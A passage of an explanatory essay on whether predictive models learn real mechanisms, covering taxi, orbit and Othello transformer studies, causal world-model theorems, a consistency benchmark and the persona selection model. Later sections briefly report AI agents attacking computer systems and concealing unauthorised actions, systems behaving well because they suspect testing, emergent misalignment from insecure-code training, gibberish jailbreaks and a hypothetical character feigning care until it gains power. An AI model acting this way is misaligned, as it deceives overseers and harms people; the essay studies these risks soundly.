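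Kleinberg and colleagues apply their idea to hip and knee replacements. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is of little use to someone who dies within a year. They used the records of 98,090 older Americans who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Not counting deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused, 4.2 percent died within a year. They trained a model on two-thirds of these patients and tested it on the rest. Of the tenth it rated most at risk, 24 percent died in that period.

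Giving the operations planned for higher-risk patients to eligible patients at lower risk would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. The forecast helps, but someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is fair.

Choosing whom to operate on is also less purely a prediction problem than deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The model learned from patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, but the people proposed to take their places had not had the operation. If surgeons had turned some of them down for reasons missing from the records, the model may have underestimated their risk. The researchers also had to assume that surgery doesn't affect survival after the first month.

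A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial faces a similar difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues count this as a prediction problem, since the decision depends on whether the person would commit a crime. But the judge needs P(crime | do(release)), while the records contain only P(crime | released), for people earlier judges thought safe enough to release. So one has to ask how the action will affect the outcome, and also whether people were already taking such actions when someone collected the data, and how they chose whom to take them on.

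Whether acting on a forecast changes the outcome can also depend on how many people use it. One driver who takes a side road because it is predicted to be clear barely affects the traffic there, but if every driver on the motorway acts on the same prediction, the side road will be full.

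## Whether networks that predict well have learned the mechanism

Networks with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently in new conditions, as D'Amour's image classifiers did. To learn what the scores don't show, researchers have trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know, such as a street map, a board game or planets circling a star. They can then check whether a network has acquired a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules behind its data. The term is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

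### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated millions of taxi rides and wrote each as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Without providing a map, they trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from nearly shortest routes and some from random walks.

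The networks did well on ordinary tests. Given an origin and destination that were not paired in training, they produced a valid route between 96 and 99 percent of the time. The shortest-route network found the shortest route in 97 percent of cases, and almost every turn the networks predicted was legal.

But predicting a legal turn can be easier than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is illegal only if that column is full. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which every column has room is:

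(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The researchers therefore devised stricter tests. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, both can continue in exactly the same ways. A network that always follows this rule would score 1, but the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes as often as the network had made them, and those routes gave a map much closer to the real one.

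The last test was detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid:

| Chance of a forced turn | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

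The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. If the test rides were similar, about two-thirds of them would have had no forced turns at the 1 percent rate, since 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68. That is close to the share the network completed, so it probably failed on most rides that had even one. Random walks contain many wrong turns, but shortest routes contain none, so this network had seen no examples of how to recover from one.

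Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the networks were far from recovering the street map, but this now looks wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the numbers inside it during a ride and found a recognisable pattern for nearly every intersection. They could locate the taxi from these patterns with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also work out where a legal move would lead in 89 percent of cases.

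The network might have contained these patterns without using them, so Beckmann and colleagues edited them. They took rides that were one turn from the destination and swapped in the pattern for a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. With the edit, the network gave the turn that would have been right from the substituted intersection in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with none without it.

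The network failed because it stopped representing the taxi's position correctly. It stores patterns for about 4,500 intersections in 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. If the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then gives a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly on long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern during the ride, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent.

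Failures can therefore mislead observers just as successes can. The network behind the strange map that Vafa's team drew had a good internal map but tracked its position poorly, and the drawing made the internal map look false. A false map and poor tracking need different repairs, since a network that loses its position on long rides may only need more of them in its training. The case also shows that an accurate representation of the world isn't enough for success in new conditions. A smaller random-walk network, whose map was about as good, completed 78 percent of the detour rides.

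For the shortest-route network, the original verdict seems right. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 percent of its intersections with the same reliability.

### Simulated solar systems

Kepler described the shape of a planet's orbit, and Newton explained it by a force. In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

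They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you'd get by assuming the planets don't move.

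To find out what lay behind these predictions, the team developed a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when several fit the data. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics will extrapolate from a few new measurements of a planet in ways that depend on masses, positions and velocities. The probe checks whether a network's extrapolations also depend on these quantities.

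The procedure is easiest to follow in a simpler world that the team also used, a line with five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The moves "right, left, right" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. For a network trained on such sequences, the probe works like this:

1. The researchers give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. They train a copy of the network a little further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
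3. They use this copy to predict labels for sequences it hasn't seen.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time.

If the network keeps track of position, its copies will nearly always give the two sequences above the same label as each other. If it relies on something else, such as the last move, they will often disagree. The team calculated two scores:

respecting states = P(same label | same position)

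distinguishing states = P(different labels | different positions)

They rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, because a network that gives every sequence the same label respects states perfectly but distinguishes none. The transformer's predicted moves on the five-position line were always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 for respecting positions and 0.68 for distinguishing them.

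For the solar systems, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the team used simple formulas to calculate numerical labels from these. The network did poorly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then tested Newton's law directly. They trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its star, which is

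*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data. The rest should follow from the distance. If the force is 9 units at a distance of 2, it must be 4 units at a distance of 3.

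The network's predictions were poor. To describe them, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples, and it returned five different laws:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
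| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. The researchers applied the same procedure to a very simple learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure recovered Newton's law all five times. The formula search therefore didn't cause the network's failure.

The five formulas, however, are short descriptions of bad predictions, and not necessarily laws that the network follows. A program that searches errors for patterns may well find a different pattern in each sample. The firmer result is that a network that predicted positions almost perfectly could not adjust a force for distance, even after extra training on forces.

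The network also had little need to represent forces in its original training. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict their motion. The team tried again with pairs of bodies of similar mass and still did not recover the law of gravity, but two such bodies also move in ellipses. Simulations in which planets disturb one another, as Neptune disturbs Uranus, would be a fairer test.

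Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten true forces, without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data included a great deal of text about Newton's law, so the result suggests that a model can be trained on the law and still not apply it when the question doesn't mention it. Developers have released much stronger models since, and the experiment is weak evidence about them.

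### Enough of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Vafa's team trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, and more than 99 percent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves.

The researchers then trained one network further to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough of the board to list the legal moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

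The inductive bias probe gave the same result. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart different boards that allow the same moves, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap. The gap could matter to someone who wants to know which player has more discs, though not to someone who only wants legal moves.

But these networks had learned something about the board beyond its legal moves. When the team trained the transformer further to tell which colour had more discs, it reached 96 percent accuracy, while an identical network without the earlier training on Othello games reached only 75 percent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on another Othello network. When Li's team altered that network's internal version of the board, its predicted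 moves changed to match, even for boards unlike those in its training.

Grouping states by the moves they allow is not always a fault in a network, either. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. If the network mixes up two of these intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, and it often recovers the correct location before the error does any harm.

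Training data made a large difference in Othello too. In their earlier study, Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on two of Li's networks. The network trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly. Skilled players avoid most of the positions that bad moves lead to, just as shortest routes avoid most wrong turns. Models trained on records of experts doing a job well may therefore be poorly prepared for situations where something goes wrong.

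### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

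They made three changes. First, they gave the network ordinary numbers instead of bins. This made small errors build up from one prediction to the next, until planets fell into the star or flew away. They fixed that by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle small errors in them.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws explain why this matters. Over a short time step,

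next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives only a planet's current and previous positions also needs the planet's acceleration to predict the next position. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so to predict well, the network has to calculate something equivalent to the force. A network that receives 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

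Liu and colleagues looked for both quantities with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies the numbers inside a network by fixed weights and adds up the results, and researchers choose the weights that best reproduce a quantity they are looking for. The R² values were:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

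The same type of network can therefore resemble Newton's model or Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it receives. The Kepler-like network predicted better over long periods, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on familiar orbits would have picked the Kepler-like one.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like network would do better in conditions unlike its training. That probably depends on what changes. If a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using many from before the collision, while one that uses two positions should soon be right again. But if the star lost half its mass, the Newton-like network would also go wrong, because every star in these simulations had the same mass and the network could not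 have learned that a lighter star pulls less.

A linear probe also can't show whether a network uses the information it encodes. The probe for force reached about 0.9 even in the Kepler-like network. To show that the Newton-like network predicts by calculating forces, someone would have to change the encoded force and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly, as Beckmann and colleagues did with intersections.

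People who already knew Newton's laws chose to use two positions. Two are enough only because the stars have equal masses. If the masses varied, as they did in Vafa's simulations, the network could not work out from two positions how strongly a star pulls, and would need at least a third. Researchers studying a system with unknown laws could not use those laws to decide, and if they relied on prediction error they would tend to choose the longer history.

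### What success across many conditions would prove

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind apply to any system that makes decisions, whatever its design. Richens and Everitt illustrate theirs with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. If she assesses these patients well without trial and error, and would do equally well after many other kinds of change, she must have a good idea of how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

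The theorem is that if a system's decisions are the best possible under every intervention in a large set, an observer can use those decisions alone to reconstruct the causal relationships among all the variables that influence the outcome.

A small invented example shows how. A doctor can flag patients for extra monitoring. A flag is worth 2 points if the patient has an infection and costs 1 point if not. Half of the patients on the ward are infected, but the observer doesn't know this. Now suppose that a fraction *p* of the patients, chosen at random, receive a drug that cures the infection. The average value of a flag becomes

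3 × (1 − *p*) × ½ − 1

which is zero when *p* is one third. The doctor should flag everyone if fewer than a third have had the drug, and no one if more have. An observer who sees her switch at one third can work backwards to an infection rate of one half. By repeating this after other interventions, the observer can find out what raises or lowers the rate.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The system must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, and the observer must know how much each outcome is worth. If the system's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer can recover only an approximate causal model and may miss weak causes. The decisions also must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers taking an umbrella but not doing something that makes it rain. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this last condition, and *A Unifying Perspective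 on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that does so.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about goals, for systems whose actions do change the environment. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability *P*. An observer lets it choose between two goals: the door opens more than *k* times in 100 presses, or it opens at most *k* times. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" if *k* is well below 100*P* and "at most *k*" if *k* is well above it, so the observer can estimate *P* from the value of *k* at which the robot switches.

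In general, let *n* be the number of steps in the longest goals the system can handle, and let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The observer can then recover each probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a system achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, and *P* is one half, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50), or 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the system would have to meet the same standard on goals of up to 10,001 steps.

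A system that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to learn how likely each action is to succeed. To open one of two doors on its next move, it has to choose the door more likely to open, but it doesn't need to know the probability for either. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from such a system, even if its choices are perfect.

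This theorem assumes a finite environment that the system observes fully, in which the probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that the system observes only partly and to less general systems. The original paper also includes an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained system violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the probabilities the researchers recovered still became more accurate as it learned to handle longer goals.

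A system needs less knowledge of causes to succeed at many goals than to succeed under many interventions. Suppose two gauges always move together because one drives the other. A system can use this fact to make plans without representing which gauge is the driver, since the direction matters only when someone disconnects them.

The theorems show that if a system succeeds under a wide enough range of interventions, its decisions must carry accurate information about causes. This gives defenders of "it just needs to work" a good reply to the argument that different mechanisms can share the same record of success. But to use it, they must know that the system succeeds under all of those interventions. People who rely on a model usually want to know this too, and a finite series of tests cannot establish it without further assumptions.

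The results also concern what an observer could work out from a system's decisions. Richens and colleagues point out that they proved the policy contains a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. The theorems don't imply that a network trained for a narrower task must have a world model. The shortest-route taxi network did well only without detours, and Vafa's orbit network only had to predict the next position, so neither met the theorems' conditions.

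### Networks built from mechanisms

Researchers could design networks around mechanisms instead of hoping that mechanisms emerge from prediction. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue for doing this if the aim is scientific discovery. They call their proposal a mechanistic world model.

Such a model would hold a library of mechanisms, each with labelled slots for the kinds of quantity it connects. Gravity, for example, would have slots for two masses and a distance, and would give a force. The model would fill these slots with the masses of the Sun and Mars and the distance between them, then use the same mechanism with different numbers for the Earth and the Moon. Training would reduce prediction error across many systems at once, with penalties for complicated mechanisms and for failing to reuse them. Asaph Hall's altered law of gravity failed a similar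 test because it fitted Mercury but not the Moon.

Posner and colleagues think that researchers who study a network after training can find only what training has put there. They report that networks trained on proteins contain features that match known biology, such as the places where other molecules bind, but that networks trained on gene activity in single cells have been less useful. The internal patterns of these single-cell networks seem to reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control others, and the networks have not outperformed simpler methods at predicting what happens when someone disturbs a gene. The asthma rule was dangerous for the same reason, because a pattern in observed data may not predict what happens when someone intervenes.

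Vafa's orbit study is the starkest example Posner and colleagues give, but it supports their case less than it first appears to, because Liu and colleagues got an ordinary transformer to encode force very accurately without any library of mechanisms. Posner and colleagues could answer that this is the sort of design they recommend, since Liu's team built in a piece of physics by limiting the transformer to two past positions.

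The penalty for complexity can discard a term that will matter later, a risk Haavelmo saw in economics. Training on many different systems reduces this risk only if they differ in the relevant way. A library that learned about gravity only from stars of equal mass could drop the star's mass from the law without losing accuracy on those stars.

The proposal is also still a plan. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing methods that each supply some of its parts, but say that no system yet combines them all. They add that current benchmarks do not adequately test whether a system has found the right variables and mechanisms. They also accept that predictive networks might acquire some of these properties by getting larger. The taxi experiments suggest that size alone may not be enough. The random-walk network acquired a good map although nobody designed it around one, but a network of the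 same size that learned from nearly shortest routes did not.

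## Predicting AI systems whose insides are not understood

The taxi and orbit networks were each trained on one small domain, so researchers could compare what they had learned with the truth. Nobody can make that comparison for a large language model, which has learned from an enormous range of human writing. People who use one still have to guess what it will do next, and they base their guesses on a model of their own, a set of beliefs about the network.

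### Answers that anyone can check

Some uses of AI don't require any beliefs about how the system works. If an AI system factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether the system found them by algebra or by luck.

A proof checker does the same for mathematics. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. The part of the program that decides this is small enough for experts to examine, and it applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A mathematician can therefore rely on a checked proof without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent achievements of this kind: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow,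 and a Lean version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers.

A checker makes even a very unreliable system useful. Suppose only one in 100 of its attempts at a proof is correct, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one correct proof in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The checker rejects wrong outputs, so they waste only computing time. "It just needs to work" is a sound standard here as long as the checker works.

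Someone still has to read the theorem's statement, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as typed, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. If a faulty definition describes a kind of number that cannot exist, every claim about "all" such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Reading a statement and its definitions takes much less work than reading thousands of lines of proof, but the reader must know the subject.

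Most of what people want from AI has no such checker. An agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, may delete a database before anyone can judge whether it should. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its servers has to predict what the agent will do, and usually starts with the agent's test results.

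### High scores and consistent ones

Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of how useful a good score is to someone who needs the right answer every time. Their questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several AI systems had got it wrong in four tries and at least three out of four people had got it right. This left 136 questions. They wrote three variants of each, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture without changing the reasoning, and put all 544 questions to 18 systems, six times each.

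A system's consistency on one question is the chance that four of its six answers, picked at random, are all correct. If it answered correctly *c* times, this is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of *n*. With five correct answers out of six, the score is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family, meaning a question and its three variants, is the product of the four scores. A system that makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family is therefore right 96 percent of the time but has a consistency of only 33 percent. Averaged over all the families, some of the results were:

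| System | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable when a system has to be right 16 times in a row. If each of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers had an independent 95.6 percent chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 49 percent of the time. It does better because it tends to fail repeatedly on the same question. But failure on one question is a weak predictor of failure on its close variants. If the four questions in a family were unrelated, Carbon's consistency would be 77.4 percent, only slightly below the 80.5 percent it achieved. In one family, 15 of the 18 systems failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries,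 while the other three questions together produced 11 in 324.

A tester who had tried only one of those other three would have had no warning. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the system answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle that was missing its key condition. On the original riddle, a system that remembered the answer would score the same as one that reasoned.

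These failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that AI systems had got wrong. They also didn't measure how consistent people are, since each person answered a question only once. People were right 91 percent of the time on the questions in the final test. When Carbon was set to reason less before answering, its consistency fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent, so a company that tests a system at one setting and then runs it at a lower one is using it under conditions it hasn't tested.

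Kelly and colleagues tested single questions, but an agent's errors can build up over a long task. If each of 500 steps goes right 99.9 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the agent succeeds in about 61 percent of its tasks (0.999⁵⁰⁰). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that some systems consider during tests that they might be being tested. Their good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to real use.

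People can't safely fill these gaps by assuming that what is easy for them is also easy for AI. People who tried the candidate questions did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the reverse was true of the AI systems. Across 19 finer categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for AI, with a correlation of −0.64.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, nevertheless recommends thinking about an AI assistant as if it were a person, at least when predicting its aims. In the paper's account, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. To continue a story well, the network has to keep track of what each character knows and wants, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people, as well as fictional robots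 and real chatbots. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", rewarding the answers they like. According to the persona selection model, this second stage mainly determines what sort of character the Assistant is.

Under the model, rewarding an answer during training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This change should affect everything the Assistant does.

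This would explain a finding that surprised many researchers in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained networks to write insecure computer code, and the networks then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A version of the persona idea that treats each training example as evidence about the character shows how this could happen:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

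Suppose there are three possible characters, with these invented figures:

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 97% | 1% | 45% | 2% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 28% | 65% |

Two examples are enough to make the malicious character the most likely one, and a malicious character would do harm in other ways too. If the user instead asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would write it, so the examples don't change the percentages. Researchers have found that rewording the requests in this way prevents the wider misbehaviour, even though the network trains on the same code. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only reweights characters the network already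 knows, but the arithmetic shows why the wording of the request could matter so much.

Marks and colleagues wrote their account after most of these results were known, so they could have fitted the account to the results. Experiments that change a network's activity or its training text provide better evidence. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was stronger in versions that behaved badly and that also appeared when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems to the text a network first learned from. The finished assistant behaved worse when the added descriptions showed AI systems behaving badly, and better when they showed them behaving well.

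Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first concluded in its reasoning that it was, then answered no, then apologised and said yes. Strings of near-gibberish can make some assistants carry out harmful requests, although no one would expect them to persuade a person. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a reliable chemist. This is plausible for arithmetic, but it also lets people count humanlike behaviour as evidence for the theory and dismiss other behaviour as bad portrayal. Marks and colleagues do say that the theory would be undermined by text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, like an author using the dialogue to send coded messages.

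By their account, the model predicts what an assistant will try to do, not whether it will succeed. A manager could use the model to judge whether an assistant is likely to lie about a mistake, but would need tests like those of Kelly and colleagues to find out how often the assistant miscounts the mugs.

### Who else might be in charge

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether someone who completely understood the Assistant could still be surprised by the system. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People online call such a network a "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the other extreme, the network has no goals and is more like an operating system that runs the character.

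Good predictions might not reveal which view of a network is right. Suppose a network can play a character called Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or one called Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Either way, it would give the same denial. An investigator who searched the network for signs of lying might find them in the first case, but in the second no character would be lying. The answers might also differ if a user asked about the Olympics and an event from 2023 in the same question, because Bob would know about neither.

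Evidence about real systems points both ways. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This doesn't look like a system that pursues its own goals in every setting. In another experiment, they wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before the Assistant training, the network gave both results about equal probability over many versions of the test. Something like the Assistant's preferences was therefore affecting the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.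 Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that the network only predicts text, but they don't think such observations do much to settle which view is right, because several of the others can explain the result.

Researchers' observations of the insides of networks may also be biased towards their account. Networks reuse many internal patterns from their first training when they play the Assistant, but those may be the patterns that people find easiest to recognise.

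The persona model could become less accurate as training changes. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any examples of human play, so a network can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of the second kind will give networks more opportunity to do this. They did not notice the persona model getting worse at predicting Claude during 2025, when that training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful.

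In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) accepts that the persona model is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The training text contains many helpful people but no real superintelligence, so the network will have to extrapolate from the character it has learned. During this process, developers will reward it for solving programming and mathematics problems, which is nothing like how people would choose to grow wiser. Bostock expects its values to end up different from those people would reach by reflection, and thinks the difference would be fatal.

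The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since people have observed today's assistants but not a superintelligence. The lack of examples makes the result uncertain, but it doesn't show that the result would be bad. One reader replied that people who made themselves much more intelligent would have no examples to follow either. Another suggested that developers could aim to build trustworthy AI systems that do safety research at about human level, and these systems would then work on the harder problem.

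A third reader expected the character to stay much the same as the system became more capable, but worried that training might have produced one that only pretends to care about people. Such a character might stop pretending once it had enough power. Until then, it would give the same answers as one that really cared. A behavioural test could tell the two apart only if the system were made to believe it already had that power, so researchers have a reason to look inside it.

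### Explanations outside the data they came from

An explanation of what happens inside a network can also work well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. A network contains too many numbers for anyone to follow, so researchers simplify. Suppose a network calculates its answer by adding two internal numbers, *u* and *v*. On the available data, *u* varies by about 10 and *v* by about 0.1, so *v* accounts for about 0.01 percent of the variation in the answer. A researcher who explains the network as "the answer is *u*" will be almost exactly right on that data. But if *v* varies as much as *u* in a new situation, the explanation will miss half the variation. Haavelmo's economists made the same mistake when they dropped a term that had never mattered on the flat road.

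In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small transformers either to match nested brackets or to complete computer code. Then they simplified the trained networks with standard methods, such as keeping only the directions in which the internal numbers varied most, or replacing similar internal states with a single typical one. They compared the simplified versions with the originals on data like the training data and on data that differed in a systematic way, such as brackets nested in unfamiliar structures. The simplified versions matched the originals well on the familiar data and less well on the rest. Sometimes the original handled new cases that its simplified version got wrong. In other cases the simplified version did better than the original, so someone relying on it would have trusted the network too much.

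These were small networks and older methods, so we can't tell much from the results about how often explanations of current systems fail. But they show that an explanation can be accurate on familiar data and still fail in new conditions, so researchers have to test it there too. The orbit experiments showed something similar about predictions.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper by Victoria Li and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result. The researchers tested whether examining a network's internals could predict how it would handle unfamiliar inputs. They trained hundreds of small transformers to classify sequences of brackets, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so ")(" passes only the first. The researchers left sequences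 like this out of the training data, so networks that had all learned the training task could still classify them differently.

Li and colleagues then examined attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in a sequence draws on every other. If a network's attention followed the nesting of the brackets on familiar sequences, the network was likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones. The researchers could therefore predict how a network would behave on the new sequences by examining its attention only on familiar ones.

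But the attention patterns were not always part of the mechanism. When the researchers disabled them, they found that some networks did not rely on them for the nesting rule, even though the patterns still predicted which rule those networks followed. The patterns were like a neighbour's car in her drive, which is a reliable sign that she is home but not the cause of her being there. Such a sign can be very useful, but it may fail if someone interferes with it. If a developer rewarded networks for having nested attention, they might acquire the pattern without the rule. The researchers could also compare the behaviour of hundreds of networks. A company with one new system can't do this, and has to hope that a sign found in earlier systems still holds.

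### How much of a network to explain

For years many researchers had the more ambitious aim of taking a network apart into components that people can understand and describing how those components work together, much as an engineer might recover a program's source code. This would be what Wentworth calls a gears-level model.

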